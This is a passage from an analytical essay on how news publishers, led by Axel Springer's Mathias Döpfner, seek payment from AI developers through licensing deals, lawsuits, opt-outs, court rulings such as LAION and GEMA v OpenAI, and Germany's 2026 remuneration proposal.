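Sulzberger is a litigant, and when he calls the companies' conduct theft, he assumes what his lawyers still have to prove. His numbers do support his point about price. The Times spent more than $2 billion on its journalism in 2025, so the Amazon licence covers about 1 percent of the cost. A payment of that size can establish that journalism has a price, but it does little to keep journalism going, which was Döpfner's original reason for seeking payment.

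Lawsuits have two further advantages over private deals. American procedure lets a plaintiff demand internal records from the other side, which partly achieves the disclosure that Döpfner called "the main rule" in Cannes. A victory would also set a precedent that other publishers could use without having helped pay for the case. But if the Times lost on fair use, every publisher in the country would negotiate from a weaker position, while a bad contract mainly harms the publisher that signed it. In any case, Sulzberger himself says that most news organisations lack the resources to go to court.

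Other publishers' lawsuits are convenient for Axel Springer. A Times victory would increase OpenAI's need for licences and should make Axel Springer's next contract worth more. If the Times loses, Axel Springer will still have received three years of payments. It doesn't pay the newspaper's legal costs in either case. Döpfner's remark about doing both in parallel was generous to the Times, but that approach also suited his own company.

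Other publishers have since both sued and signed deals. The Brazilian newspaper Folha sued OpenAI, then settled by signing an agreement with it. News Corp licenses its journalism to OpenAI and Meta and is suing the browser company Brave, which it accuses of scraping its content and selling it to AI companies.

### How many deals, how many lawsuits?

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tracks both. On 19 February 2025, an earlier version of its tracker, *Platforms and Publishers*, listed 100 confirmed AI deals between technology companies and publishers, and 704 news brands thought to be covered by licensing or revenue-sharing agreements. The 100 deals can't be compared directly with Kelly's 99 of September 2026, because the two lists count different things.

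There were fewer lawsuits than deals, but the number of lawsuits has grown. In December 2025 the Tow Center's researchers named eight cases that news publishers had brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in New York, as well as others in Brazil, Canada, Denmark and India. Tobitt reports that since then more than 30 American local newspaper companies, with 400 titles between them, have sued OpenAI and Microsoft, and the Seattle Times and Newsday have sued OpenAI alone.

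In October 2026 USA Today's owner sued OpenAI for more than $250 million, and a group of Canadian publishers sued Anthropic, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Who wins, who sues, who pays the price*. The same month, Google extended a pilot programme that pays for content used in new AI features, signing deals with more than 400 publications worldwide, far more than OpenAI's deals cover. But the vast majority of news publishers still lack the means for either a formal deal or a lawsuit, as the Tow Center noted when it launched its current tracker.

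## What has he asked of lawmakers, and where does he stand on opt-outs?

Publishers too small to get a contract or bring a lawsuit depend on lawmakers. Döpfner has appealed to them for much of his career, but his appeals on AI are vaguer than his old demands against Google. At Cannes in June 2023 he said that democracies should work out common rules for AI, with Europe and the United States cooperating. His most specific demand about what the rules should contain was that developers prove what they had crawled.

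His April 2024 appeal in London for a legal framework beyond existing copyright was no more detailed. According to *Axel Springer CEO on OpenAI deal*, he thought the whole industry had an interest in such a framework and put the principle above short-term money. The framework was one of three conditions he set for publishers to survive AI. Publishers themselves had to meet the other two, by not letting AI's limitations drive them and by having newsrooms leave their "political camps".

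Döpfner left open what form the law should take. A right to forbid use would again leave each publisher to bargain for itself, as the press publishers' right did. A legal claim to payment would bring in money without that bargaining, but publishers might lose the power to refuse. Döpfner has said the 2019 reform disappointed him because publishers lacked collective negotiating power, which is a good argument for a claim to payment or for collective bargaining. He is not known to have chosen between them.

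Public statements by Döpfner on the AI Act from the years of its negotiation are also hard to find, though he may have made some.

### What others asked for, and what his company asked for

Germany's creative and media associations did publicly back the AI Act. In Initiative Urheberrecht's *AI Act* (2024), an open letter dated 26 January, they urged Chancellor Olaf Scholz and four members of his government to approve the draft when EU ambassadors met a week later. They called the compromise the bare minimum of protection and argued that fair payment requires transparency about what developers use.

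The BDZV signed, as did the magazine publishers' association MVFP, journalists' unions and collecting societies. Neither Axel Springer nor Döpfner is listed as a signatory, and he had left the BDZV presidency 14 months earlier. The emphasis on transparency matches what he said at Cannes, but the letter is not evidence of his views on the AI Act. The authors' alliance Initiative Urheberrecht asked the Bundestag for an opt-in rule in *Leitplanken für generative KI* (2026), but that paper is not evidence of his views either.

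Axel Springer's own lobbying is more closely tied to Döpfner. The company filed its entry on AI and copyright in the Lobbyregister on 25 June 2024, two months after his London appearance. The entry's two-sentence description was unchanged in the June 2026 version. Both sentences concern training, and neither mentions opt-outs or chatbot answers. The company may have said much more in meetings, but in the register it asked Berlin for payment for training, the kind of payment he considered less important.

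In the United States, Axel Springer spends $110,000 a quarter on in-house lobbying about AI and copyright, according to Legis1. American disclosure forms give one total for all the subjects a company lobbies on, so the figure is better read as an upper limit. The company also supports the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, a bill that would make crawlers identify themselves and state their purpose. That is less disclosure than Döpfner wants, but it would help publishers that want to refuse AI crawlers, because a website can't turn away a crawler that poses as a human reader.

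### What his demand for proof implies

A direct statement by Döpfner on opt-outs is also hard to find. His demand that developers prove what they crawled only partly shows his position.

Suppose a developer hands over a complete log of its crawling, and the log includes Politico's story about the draft EU regulation. Under an opt-in rule, the log would almost settle the matter, because the developer would have to show it had permission to copy the story. Under Article 4, the log would settle much less, because the copying would be lawful and free unless Politico had reserved its rights. If it had, the log would help a court decide whether the reservation was in place on the day of the crawl, but the court would also have to decide whether the reservation was machine-readable.

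Reversing the burden of proof would therefore make opt-outs easier to enforce, but it would bring no money to publishers that never objected. For Döpfner's scheme, in which developers pay fees in proportion to what they crawled, lawmakers would also have to end free copying under Article 4. They could do that without an opt-in rule by introducing statutory remuneration for training. Developers would then have to pay but wouldn't need each publisher's permission, and publishers wouldn't have to object first. The German states jointly asked for such remuneration in 2025 so that journalism could continue to pay for itself, according to the state government of North Rhine-Westphalia.

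Opt-outs are nonetheless useful to a company like Axel Springer, because they let an EU publisher sell training licences for articles that anyone can read online. Without an opt-out, a developer that relies on Article 4 already has permission to train on those articles and doesn't need to pay for it.

### How an opt-out can fail

The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a German nonprofit that compiles datasets of captioned images, for copying his work from a platform whose terms reserved the rights. The Higher Regional Court in Hamburg ruled against him in December 2025. Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025) explains that the judges required a reservation to be one that software can interpret well enough to exclude the protected content automatically. The platform's reservation, a sentence in ordinary legal prose, did not meet that requirement. It also did not mention text and data mining,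 so a program would have had to work out whether it covered that use.

The court judged the case by the technology available in late 2021, when LAION made the copies. Language models that could reliably read such terms were not yet widely available then. Paul Keller, who wrote the analysis for the think tank Open Future, doubts that a court would decide the same way about copying in 2025. In 2024, the lower court had suggested that a reservation in plain language might be enough, given what language models can read. Publishers with old reservations in their terms of use may therefore lose claims over early training data but win claims over recent data. The ruling is also only indirectly about training, because LAION used the copies to check whether captions matched their images.

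Kneschke would have lost even with a valid reservation of rights, because the court found that the exception for scientific research, which has no opt-out, also covered the copying. This is a serious gap for newspapers, since a nonprofit may be able to build a dataset under the research exception and companies may then train on it. The companies would need a legal basis for their own copies, but a publisher would have to find out about those copies before it could challenge them.

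Other courts have set different standards. An Amsterdam court required in 2024 that automated systems be able to detect and process a reservation in practice, while in 2025 a Danish court accepted a ban on scraping in a website's public policy. Technical standards are also unsettled. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, had defined only two terms by December 2025 and was not close to agreeing on either. The company Cloudflare has introduced signals that let a website treat training, AI answers and ordinary search separately. If developers obey the signals, a publisher could refuse one use and license another, which would suit Döpfner. The European Commission (2026) called effective means of reserving rights crucial in its reply to a European Parliament resolution.

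### Bitkom's case for the exception

Bitkom's *Update on AI & Copyright*, a position paper from the German digital industry's association, defends the present system. Its basic principle is that anyone who may lawfully read something may also analyse it by machine. Publishers that object can say so in robots.txt, a file that gives instructions to crawlers. Almost 84 percent of the sites in a 2024 survey used one. The largest developers run separate crawlers for training, so a newspaper can block the training crawlers and still appear in other services. In Bitkom's view, compulsory payment would burden start-ups most, push training out of Europe and bring each author very little.

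Bitkom supports this by pointing out that American organisations produced 40 frontier models in 2024, while European ones produced three. This gap is poor evidence about copyright because Europe also has far less computing power and AI funding, as Bitkom notes, and American developers have built their lead while US courts are still deciding whether their training was lawful.

Bitkom's argument from existing contracts is more awkward for Döpfner. AI companies have signed multi-year agreements with European publishers under current law, and Bitkom warns that a compulsory scheme would replace market prices with lower official ones. Axel Springer's agreement with OpenAI is one example, so the deal that Döpfner hoped would establish a principle also helps those who say no new law is necessary. But Bitkom admits that licensing does not scale to the volume and diversity of data that models need.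 If publishers relied on such deals alone, most would get nothing for training.

Bitkom also rejects a presumption of use, an idea close to what Döpfner wanted in 2023. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has called for a presumption that developers could rebut and that would cover AI answers as well as training. Bitkom considers this unworkable because Europe has no copyright register, models are trained on billions of items and nobody has a complete index of online content.

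That is a reasonable objection for a photograph that circulates without its creator's name. It is weaker for a newspaper, because most of its articles appear under its own domain, and a developer can search its crawl records for that domain. Bitkom itself tells rightsholders there is a "reasonable likelihood" that a developer took their pages if it scraped large parts of the open web and the pages carried no opt-out. A rebuttable presumption would let a judge start from a similar assumption.

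### What courts have given publishers

In autumn 2026, Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General at the European Court of Justice, gave publishers some support in a case about chatbot answers. His advice does not bind the judges. The case, Like Company v Google, began when a Hungarian publisher of news portals alleged that Google's Gemini had reproduced its articles and made them available without permission.

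Szpunar thinks a chatbot that retrieves press articles to answer a question can infringe publishers' rights, according to *EuGH-Gutachten*, an agency report of 3 November. One test is whether the chatbot gained access unlawfully, for example by getting round a paywall. Another is whether its answer recognisably reuses the article's form of expression, leaving readers no reason to open the original. He would leave the facts free to use, so that publishers' rights do not give them a monopoly on news.

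In the Brussels example, this would help Politico against a chatbot that repeats its opening paragraphs. It would probably not help against one that describes the draft regulation in four sentences of its own, though readers may have just as little reason to click. Developers would therefore face less legal risk the better their chatbots paraphrase. If the judges follow Szpunar, existing law will only partly meet Döpfner's demand for payment for answers, which supports his view that publishers need something beyond current copyright law.

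Szpunar gave Döpfner almost no support on training. He considered the Hungarian court's two questions about it inadmissible because there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. Döpfner's proposal to reverse the burden of proof was meant to solve this problem of missing evidence. Szpunar added that training on protected works is "freely permitted" within the text and data mining exception.

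A Munich court had gone further for rightsholders on 11 November 2025 in GEMA v OpenAI, a case brought by the German collecting society for music over the lyrics of nine songs. The court held that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics, that this was copying inside the model, and that the text and data mining exception did not cover it. It also found that ChatGPT's output infringed copyright. Authors' Rights Initiative's *Six hours of intense information absorption around the topic of GenAI* (2025), a press release by the alliance behind the January 2024 letter, describes the judgment as a welcome boost to a new mood in politics.

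If the exception doesn't cover memorised text, a developer needs permission for it even when the rightsholder hasn't opted out, so for that text the rule is in effect opt-in. Bitkom disputes the premise, arguing that models learn statistical patterns and reproduce passages only rarely and under adversarial prompting, but simple prompts were enough in the Munich case.

Newspapers may gain less from the ruling than songwriters. Popular lyrics are easier for a model to memorise because they appear on many websites, while a local news report may appear on only one. GEMA was also able to prove its case by getting ChatGPT to output the lyrics. If a model was trained on a publisher's articles but cannot reproduce them, the publisher would have no proof of use and no claim to payment under this reasoning.

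### Berlin's proposal

The German government now wants providers of generative AI to pay when their systems produce texts, music or videos that compete with human works, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *Bundesregierung will KI-Anbieter zur Kasse bitten* (2026). The news agency dpa reported the proposal, part of the government's response to an EU consultation on copyright, on 27 November 2026. Collecting societies would distribute the money, but only to rightsholders who let developers train on their works for free. Those who opt out of training could still negotiate their own licences.

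Justice minister Stefanie Hubig had explained the idea earlier that month. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Bundesregierung will Vergütung für KI-Output* that she wants payment whether or not a particular work is recognisable in the output. Rightsholders can usually prove that a developer trained on their work only if the output contains a recognisable version of it. Foreign law is also a problem for them, since a Munich court applied American law to the training that the music generator Suno had done in the United States. EU law would govern content generated in the EU, wherever the developer trained the model.

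This would give Döpfner the new legal basis for payment that he asked for in London, and its use of collecting societies resembles his music model. Like Drexl's levy, it has the advantage that nobody has to trace an article through a model. But it would not give him separate payment for training, since publishers would have to allow training for free to get a share.

Opting out would then mean choosing individual contracts over payments from the collecting society. Suppose, with invented figures, that a regional newspaper could expect €40,000 a year from the society and no developer would offer it a licence. It would take the €40,000. If Axel Springer could expect €2 million from the society and €10 million from its own contracts, it would opt out and keep negotiating. The small publishers Döpfner said he wanted to protect would gain from the proposal, but his own company might receive nothing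 from the new fund, and the law would create another division in the industry.

The government's position on proof is fairly close to his. According to Schwarzkopp (2026), in *Bundesregierung will Suno & Co für generierte Musik zur Kasse bitten*, providers that offer models in the EU would have to show that they comply with EU copyright law, wherever they trained those models, and rightsholders would find it easier to opt out and to check whether developers had respected the opt-out. Proof of compliance might still fall short of the list of crawled works that he demanded, because a developer could perhaps meet the requirement by documenting how its crawler handles opt-outs.

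The proposal is vaguest about the payment he ranked highest. The government recognises that media companies lose visitors, advertising and subscriptions because of AI answers built from current news, and says they must be paid appropriately. But for now it asks only for a review of whether EU copyright law has gaps here and whether publishers can enforce their right. A newspaper might get money from the general fund because AI-written texts compete with its articles, but that is different from being paid each time a chatbot fetches one of its stories.

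The government itself warns that new rules could make AI models more expensive or less available. A justice ministry spokesman could not yet say how it would enforce payment against Chinese providers, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Urheberrecht*. It is also unclear which output counts as competing with human work. A generated news article surely does, but a two-line answer about a council vote might not.

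Fourteen other EU states have joined Germany in pressing the Commission for a copyright bill. Cornelißen reports that the Commission plans a package for the second quarter of 2027 that touches on copyright. The Commission has not said whether the package will include the German model. The previous reform took five years to get from the Commission's proposal to German law.
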